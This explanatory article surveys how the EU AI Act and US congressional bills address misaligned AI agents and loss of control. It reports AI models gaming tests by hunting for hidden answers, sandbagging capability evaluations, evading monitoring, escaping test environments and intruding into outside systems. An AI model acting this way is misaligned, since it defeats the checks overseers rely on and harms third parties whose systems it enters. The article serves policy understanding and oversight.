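# How national legislatures have responded to the risk of misaligned AI agents

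## What misaligned agents are and what a legislature can do about them

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, running code or acting on other computer systems. Some agents have pursued goals their developers did not intend, and since 2022 national legislatures have considered how to prevent this and how to limit the damage when prevention fails. The United States Congress has produced the most bills aimed at the risk, and the European Union has adopted binding duties that explicitly mention it. In early December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could be included in a final law.

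Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system pursues and those its developer or operator intended. "Goal" here means a pattern in what the system does, and does not imply that the system has wishes or experiences. Loss of control is a situation in which the people responsible for an AI system cannot reliably direct, correct or stop it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by over 100 experts, uses a narrower definition, limited to cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It judged that then-current systems lacked the capabilities for that, based on evidence published before December 2025 and so before the incidents of summer 2026. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects further definitions, some based on lost oversight and others on AI systems that actively undermine control. It argues that people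 can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. The definition used in a statute can determine which events a developer must report and when a government may step in.

### How training can produce the wrong goal

Conventional software follows instructions that a programmer wrote, whereas a modern AI model learns from data. Training repeatedly adjusts the strength of the connections inside a large network so that its outputs score better. In reinforcement learning, the stage that matters most for agents, the developer lets the model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. The developer chooses how to score the model, but nobody writes down the goal that the model acquires as a result.

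Suppose a developer trains an agent to repair faulty software by giving it thousands of broken programs, each with automatic tests, and rewarding it whenever the tests pass. Sometimes the agent passes by finding the fault, and sometimes by finding a copy of the correct answer elsewhere on the computer. Both earn the same reward, so training strengthens both, and the developer may end up with an agent that is good at passing tests by whatever means are available. Researchers call this reward hacking.

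*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models would look for existing answers when none were available. Nearly every model did. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then inspected the underlying storage of that history, then searched the file system for newer code or hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and they differed in how often and how far they searched. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in training environments that leaked answers.

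METR (2026), a nonprofit that works with AI companies to study their models, found similar behaviour when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In one task the model packed code into its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. METR wanted to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, so METR considered neither figure robust. It also cautioned that the wording of prompts and instructions can influence how often a model cheats.

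A model can also learn the wrong goal when its score rewards the right one. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The score had rewarded collecting the coin, as the researchers intended, but during training, going to that spot earned the same score.

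Misuse differs from misalignment because a person intends the harm. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network, the agent does what its operator intended, and investigators have a culprit to look for. The boundary is not always clear, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page that hijack somebody else's agent, and a person could deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control.

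An engineer can usually fix an ordinary software fault by finding and correcting particular lines of code, but an agent's learned goal is not located in particular lines. The agent may also pursue the wrong goal very competently, and may look for another way when something blocks it. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a rogue agent need not have malicious intent, and may simply pursue its assigned goal by methods that exceed its authorised scope.

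### Why the problem is hard for law

According to an article in Just Security, prosecutors in most ordinary criminal cases have to prove knowledge, which means showing that the accused person knew the facts that made the act a crime. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, expect agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if a human performed them. An agent has no guilty mind that a court recognises, and its developer may not have known what it would do. The main American computer-crime statute, for example, requires intent, but law firms say that no court has weighed how to find intent when a program causes the intrusion, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026).

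One possible result is that blame falls on whichever human was most closely involved. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a fatal 2018 accident involving an Uber self-driving test car. Prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and charged the safety driver.

Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should consider an AI agent's intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would instead apply objective standards, which measure conduct against a benchmark regardless of intent. Otherwise, they argue, people could use AI to escape liability. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep the question of intent and give courts factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional, without making the agent a legal person. The first approach fits more easily with existing negligence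 rules, but courts would still have to decide what a careful developer should have foreseen.

Misalignment is hard to foresee because tests may not reveal what a model has learned. Bengio and colleagues report that leading models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. Penalising bad behaviour in training can also backfire, since the model may learn to produce outputs that evade monitoring.

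This makes good results hard to interpret. METR took some comfort from the fact that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports a similarly ambiguous finding from another testing group, Apollo Research. The model mentioned being under test far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which could mean that it recognised fewer tests or only that it stopped mentioning the ones it recognised.

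A legislature also cannot simply require a person to watch agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee that in many cases agents do too much work too quickly for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

### The instruments

Legislatures have considered seven main kinds of measure, and many bills combine several of them.

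| Instrument | How it works | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Study and evaluation programmes | A public body tests AI models or develops methods for controlling agents | Before release, often before any binding duty exists |
| Published safety plans | A developer publishes and follows a plan for managing severe risks | Before release and throughout a model's use |
| Audits | An outside organisation checks the developer's safety measures | Before release or at set intervals |
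| Incident reports | A developer tells the government about dangerous events within a deadline | After an incident |
| Shutdown powers | A developer keeps a means of stopping its models, and in some bills the government can order a stop | During or after an incident, though the means must exist beforehand |
| Liability | Courts make a developer pay for harm | After harm, though the prospect of paying may change conduct earlier |
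| Bans | The law forbids anyone to develop or deploy a class of AI system | Before training |

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It also gives them 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Federal proposals range more widely. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several, including the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for outside assessments and a power to suspend development, and the AI Kill Switch Act. It also lists a planned ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most tasks) and a bill asking the National Institute of Standards and Technology for guidelines on controlling agents. A discussion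 draft called the CLAIM Act would let people sue developers when an AI system causes harm through conduct that would be unlawful for a person, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*.

Each instrument has a weakness. An audit is limited by the tests that auditors use. Incident reporting works only if somebody notices the incident. Liability compensates victims but comes too late for irreversible harm. A shutdown order works only if the developer can still stop the model. Developers can't stop an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run its files, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall such models after release. A ban acts earliest, but it requires lawmakers to define a kind of system that may not exist yet.

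There is also a gap in timing, because many rules are written as if a company first develops a model and then releases it, but companies also use models internally for months of real work. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that New York's RAISE Act, a state law similar to California's, extends some duties to "extensive" internal use without defining the word, and that its public transparency reports are still tied to external release. This matters in practice because the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were being tested at the time.

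### Which developers a law covers

Lawmakers generally want to cover the most capable systems and leave small companies alone. They need a trigger that a regulator can check, and the most common one is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations and lets officials designate models below it case by case. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

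CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains the appeal of using a training compute threshold to decide which models to regulate. For a given type of model, training compute correlates strongly with capability, and regulators can measure it fairly easily. A high threshold also automatically exempts developers without tens of millions of dollars to spend.

The correlation between training computation and capability has weakened as developers have found other ways to improve their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to OpenAI's o1 models of September 2024, which improved when they used more computation while answering a question. The small version, o1-mini, outperformed many larger models at coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that takes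 10^26 operations of training in one design might take only 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold, in another that computes more at the time of use. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dozens of small models working together may be as dangerous as one large model, and that how to count training computation is itself contentious. A statute would have to specify, for instance, whether computation from failed training runs counts.

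Training cost is a second measure. SB 1047's sponsors added a floor of $100 million because computation gets cheaper every year, and a threshold set only by a fixed number of operations would eventually have covered ordinary models. A cost floor prevents this, but it also makes it more likely that a capable model that was cheap to train falls outside the law.

The third option is to cover companies by size. California's SB 53 defines large developers partly by revenue, and Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest using annual spending on AI research, with $1 billion as an example threshold. Such a law can cover everything a company does, including its security and its internal use of models. But it would miss a small firm with a dangerous model, and a revenue test would also miss a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing.

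Lawmakers could instead make dangerous behaviour the trigger for regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for it. They also doubt that rules on use can deal with misalignment, because the problem arises in training and users have little ability to detect it. They are persuasive about where the fault originates, but the user often decides how much damage it can do. For example, a bank that lets an agent move money takes a risk that thresholds for developers don't measure.

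Compute thresholds still have defenders. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls them the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation, and even *Beyond Training* would keep them as a first screen.

### How a bill becomes law in the United States

Congress has two chambers, the House of Representatives and the Senate, and only their members can introduce bills. Many AI proposals are discussion drafts, which no member has introduced. Once introduced, a bill normally goes to the committee responsible for its subject, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). The committee's chair decides whether the bill gets any attention, and most bills get none. If the committee takes up a bill, it votes on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

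A bill's subject matter can slow it considerably. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a 269-page AI draft that, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its drafters split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved its share in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

A simple majority can pass most bills in the House. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes three-fifths of the members, or 60 votes, so a minority can block a bill. Both chambers must pass identical text. The president then has ten days, excluding Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts them at 56 Senate seats and at least 259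 House seats, short of the 60 votes needed to end Senate debate and of two-thirds in either chamber. Sponsors sometimes attach a proposal to a bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

Bills that have not become law lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, and the current one ends in January 2027. Sponsors who want to continue must then reintroduce their bills, and the committees start over.

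## The European Union's AI Act and its duties on loss of control, 2021 to 2026

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law in force that deals with loss of control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, then agreed on a common text, which became Regulation 2024/1689, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It applies directly in all 27 member states.

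### How general-purpose models entered the law

The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Most other systems faced few or no requirements. This scheme did not suit a general-purpose model, which can write a poem, screen job applicants or run code depending on the user. Its developer has no single intended use to declare, so most of the responsibility would have fallen on the companies that applied the model.

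In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member governments adopted a common position that would have extended some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023, voting 499 to 28 for duties on the developers of "foundation models", large models that other companies adapt to many purposes. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing, and design for several qualities including "corrigibility", meaning that people can correct the system.

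Civil society groups had pressed for such duties. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, organised a statement by more than 50 experts and institutions arguing that developers should not be able to sign away responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, also wanted the law to cover general-purpose models. But executives of more than 150 companies, including Siemens and Airbus, wrote that Parliament's version would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

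In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments jointly opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. They reasoned that the risk lies in how people use AI rather than in the technology itself. France and Germany also each had a young AI company to protect, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the law should regulate products rather than the models they are built on.

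A law that covered only products would have put the duty to address misalignment on companies that usually can't detect or remove a fault acquired in training.

Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023, with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. Parliament approved the final text in March 2024, and the Act entered into force that August.

### The duties on the most capable models

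The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models and can spread at scale to the companies and people who use them. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The definition does not cover a badly made agent that runs on a weak model, even if it does great damage to one customer.

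Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must then notify the Commission. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*, the developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission can amend the criteria as technology changes.

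Article 55 of the European Union's Act sets out four duties for developers of these models:

- Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its release or its use.
- Track serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the authorities without undue delay.
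- Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The four duties in Article 55 do not mention misalignment by name, but Recital 110 of the Act refers to it. Recitals are numbered explanations that precede the articles. They create no duties of their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. Recital 110 lists risks that international bodies have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and states that a model's autonomy and access to tools influence systemic risk. A developer would therefore find it hard to argue that Article 55 covers only misuse by criminals.

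The developer of the coding agent that learned to pass tests by any available means would have to test for that tendency, reduce the risk and watch for it after release. It is less certain that the developer would also have to report an escape, because the Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. An agent that breaks out of a test and reads another company's files may cause none of these.

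### Human oversight and the 2026 postponement

Article 14, in the part of the Act that regulates uses, requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also remain aware of people's tendency to trust machines too much.

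The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. If a company uses an agent to read job applications, rank candidates and send rejections, the developer must build in a way to stop the agent, and the employer must assign competent people to supervise it. If the agent started rejecting everyone over 50, a supervisor should be able to notice, stop it and reverse the rejections. These duties would not cover the same agent if it were repairing software, since that is not ordinarily a high-risk use. Agents also often work too fast for a supervisor to notice a problem in time to stop it.

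Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties. In November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology laws. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the proposal linked its delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check compliance with them. Civil society groups opposed the package, saying it weakened protections that Parliament had already agreed.

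The final Omnibus law entered into force in July 2026, days before the original deadline. It replaced that deadline with two fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until those dates, no company has a duty under Article 14 to provide a means of stopping a high-risk system. The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, so the EU rules on loss of control that apply in 2026 are the ones for those models.

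### The Code of Practice

Article 55 does not specify how much testing is enough, so the Act lets developers rely on codes of practice to demonstrate compliance. Independent experts drafted the first code, and the EU published it on 10 July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, which concerns only models with systemic risk, requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

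The Code describes loss of control as the risk that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals. This definition is broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which covers only the most extreme cases.

A signatory first writes a framework that defines levels of risk and states which levels it will accept. For each model, it then works out how harm could happen and tests what the model can do. It must also consider what tools the model will have and how the model tends to behave, including any tendency to collude with other AI systems or disregard the law. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that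 supervises these models. It must also have outside evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already found safe or it cannot find qualified evaluators.

The Code also goes further than the Act on incident reporting. Signatories must make a first report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and serious harm to health, property, fundamental rights or the environment within fifteen. The five-day category is the most relevant to escaped agents because it includes cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights, the numbers that make it work, out of the developer's systems.

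The main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but it must rely largely on evidence from the company.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Mistral had opposed rules for models in 2023 but accepted a detailed version of them two years later. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by Article 55. According to Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, a developer that has not signed the Code must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance.

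### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market by the August 2025 start date have until August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Whether a provider is in violation can therefore depend on when it released its model.

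Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, examine models, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model from the EU market. Under Article 101 it can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is €600 million.

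The procedural rules followed on 10 August. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), officials can demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. They may also ask the developer to switch off any logging that would show what they are testing. This could help with models that behave differently when tested, since a developer that doesn't know the tests can't train a model to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, based on preliminary evidence of a violation. It can do this before it opens formal proceedings.

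These powers are less useful when a test goes wrong inside a company, because recalling a model from the European market does not shut it down on a server in California.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about twenty others received questions on copyright and training data. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the safety questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

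Several incidents soon tested the reporting duty. Four security researchers found that between May and July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's made 14,666 edits to a German wiki for developers. The agents used the wiki as a noticeboard to store results and share answers, and in some cases tried to get around their own restrictions. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report but would not say when, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026).

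A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, in which its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

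The Commission then concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had volunteered documents about their agents' intrusions into other organisations, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, Constantin writes, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission sent more questions on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported Virkkunen's remarks that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

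In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources as saying that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. At that point, the Commission had not announced any fine, recall or formal proceedings under these rules.

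Critics doubt that the AI Office has enough people. It employs around 125, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, and an earlier count by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, found that fewer than a third worked on AI safety. The office's access to models can also depend on the US government. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after American export control orders. An anonymous EU official told AFP, the newspaper's source, that Europe's dependence on American technology might make the bloc hesitate to use its full powers. Three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell nevertheless urged EU leaders in a letter to go through every stage of enforcement, up to fines and removal from the market.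 Uuk reports that they also want the EU to verify developers' claims itself.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for such work. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation", built around the moment a company puts something on the market. On this reading, the Act does not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory before release, even if it breaks into a European company. Four members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have warned that the rules leave Europeans unprotected during research and testing.

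The Commission rejects this. It told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier says it can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. The Act's text gives this position some support. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* explains that developers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Requiring tests before release would make little sense if the duties did not cover a dangerous failure during those tests.

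The Commission's case is strongest when the model under test is already on sale in Europe, because the company then has continuing duties for it, and weakest when the company never releases the model. Bloomberg's sources describe an approach in which the Commission would treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission could then penalise poor preparation without claiming that the Act governs every experiment, but it would still have to show that the duty to assess risk had already begun.

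### Do rules for models reach the agents built on them?

The Act has no separate category for AI agents. It distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus the software that puts it to use. An agent is usually a system, because it is a model with instructions, tools and permission to act.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking agent on a large developer's model. The developer has duties under Article 55, but the travel company doesn't take these on unless it modifies the model heavily. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold for this: a modification that uses about a third of the computation used to train the original. Booking travel is also not a high-risk use. The company has to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, but the Act does not require it to test whether the finished agent stays within its instructions, even though the company chose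 the agent's permissions and may have given it a credit card. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told AFP that if a model hacks a website after its developer has sold it, "we don't know" who is ultimately responsible.

The Act's defenders reply that the duties on the model already take agents into account. Recital 110 lists autonomy and access to tools as factors that affect risk, and recital 114 calls for protection whether a model stands alone or forms part of a system. The Code requires signatories to consider how others will integrate their models and to monitor those models after release. The developer therefore has to anticipate its model's use in agents, and it is usually the company best able to correct a fault caused by training.

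This reply works well for faults that would appear in almost any agent built on the model, but less well for faults that depend on a particular combination of tools and permissions, because a developer can't test every product that its customers build. In its online guidance on the Act, the European Commission has described its thinking on agents as "only preliminary at this stage", and it has sought contractors to help evaluate the safety of agents. In November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside experts and interest groups, discussed agents as a possible subject for its future advice.

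Liability law might fill part of the gap, but the EU has shelved a proposed directive that would have made it easier to hold AI companies accountable for harm. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Gori points out that the revised directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left the company's control against its will. If an agent escaped, a court would have to decide whether that argument is a sufficient defence or whether the company must also show what it did to prevent the escape.

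## Proposals in the United States Congress before the 2026 incidents, 2022 to 2025

Between 2022 and 2025, members of the United States Congress introduced several bills on severe risks from AI. The early ones mostly concerned people misusing AI. A July 2024 bill appears to be the first to describe misalignment, which it treated as a subject for government research. In September 2025, two senators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to take part in federal testing for misalignment. Neither bill has become law.

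### From catastrophe planning to alignment research

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* in June of that year. It would have set up a committee of senior officials to assess threats to civilisation, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. Its definition of these threats included "intentional or accidental threats" from emerging technologies but did not mention AI. The word "accidental" could cover an AI system that does something its developer never intended, but it could equally cover an accident with an engineered virus. In its report on the bill, the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2022) mentioned AI only as a technology that people might abuse. The bill put no obligations on companies. Congress passed a revised version that December as part of the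 annual defence bill.

In May 2023 Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced a bill on nuclear weapons. It would have barred federal money for launching one with an autonomous system that is not under "meaningful human control", according to LegiScan's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023). Human control would have given some protection against a misaligned system, as well as a hacked or faulty one. But the bill applied to the government's own weapons and not to how companies train or test their models. Tech Policy Press' *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) lists Representative Ted Lieu among the House sponsors. Lieu returned to the question of human control in 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act.

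In September 2023, Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, published an outline for a licensing system. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) would have required companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, companies would have had to manage risks, test models before deployment and report adverse incidents. The outline did not mention misaligned behaviour, though such tests could have revealed it. The harms it listed included privacy violations, election interference and deepfakes. It also called for "safety brakes", by which it meant notice to people affected by automated decisions and a right to human review, not a means of stopping a model.

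The *Department of Energy AI Act*, proposed in July 2024, directly addressed unintended behaviour. It defined "alignment" as a field of safety research that aims to make AI systems behave as humans intend. It also listed seven dangerous abilities for the department to study. Two were the ability to deceive a human operator or act against the operator's goals, and the ability to act autonomously in ways that conflict with human intentions. The other five concerned classified information, weapons, malware and public trust. The bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years for a wider programme of AI research. It put no duties on companies, so the department could have studied their most advanced models only with their cooperation.

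Five senators led by Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024, two weeks before that Congress ended. The bill would have let a new office in the Commerce Department forbid the release of a dangerous model. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks* as the first detailed bill devoted to extreme risks from frontier models. However, the office could have required tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

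The bill measured a model's risks, including cyber risk, against what a person could do without access to the model. That comparison can show how much a model would help a criminal, but it is a poor guide to what the model might do unasked, such as attack computers. When Senator Maggie Hassan's office announced the bill, it likewise described the aim as defending frontier models against misuse by foreign adversaries. The bill lapsed without a vote.

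### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later regulation. It would require the Department of Energy to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within 90 days of enactment. The department already has 17 national laboratories and runs classified computing for the nuclear stockpile, as the 2024 energy bill had pointed out.

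The duties would apply to developers of any system whose training used more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. "Developer" includes a company that owns, substantially modifies, or takes steps to begin training such a system. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. This would stop the department from expanding its own reach, but it would also make the law slow to adapt if developers learned to build equally capable models with less training computation.

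Every covered developer would have to take part in the programme and provide the materials that the department requests, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. The bill has no rules on how the department must protect these files, even though anyone who stole the weights could run the model. The 2024 Commerce bill, by contrast, required procedures for protecting proprietary and sensitive information.

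A developer that did not comply could not deploy its model. "Deploy" means to release, sell or otherwise give access to a system outside the developer's custody, including through open-source releases. The fine for violating any of these rules would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a full year of minimum fines would be less than 2% of revenue, so the ban on deployment would probably matter more.

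The two bills set the same compute threshold and define "deploy" in nearly the same way, but they differ in what the government would test for and what it could do with the results.

| | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024) | AI Risk Evaluation Act (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Department in charge | Commerce | Energy |
| Who tests the model | The developer, with a test that the government designs | The department, with outside assessors where feasible |
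| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber | Loss of control, scheming, weaponisation, threats to infrastructure, and harm to civil liberties, competition and jobs |
| Power to forbid a release | Yes, after a review of up to 90 days | No express power |
| Appeals | To the Secretary of Commerce | No process set out |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million a day, and up to ten years in prison for knowingly releasing a forbidden model | At least $1 million a day |
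| Funding authorised | $50 million | None |

### How the bill defines loss of control and scheming

The department would collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios. The bill defines such a scenario as one in which an AI system does any of the following:

- acts contrary to its instructions or programming
- departs from rules that its designers or operators have set
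- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- operates beyond its intended scope
- pursues goals other than the intended ones
- subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that is harmful to humanity

The fifth item describes misalignment in almost the usual words. The first is so broad that it would cover a chatbot that replies in English when asked for French. This breadth does little harm in a programme that collects data, since testers can ignore trivial errors. It would be a bigger problem if Congress later used the same definition to decide when a company must report an incident or when the government may shut down a model. A law that used the much narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report* might not apply until it was too late to help.

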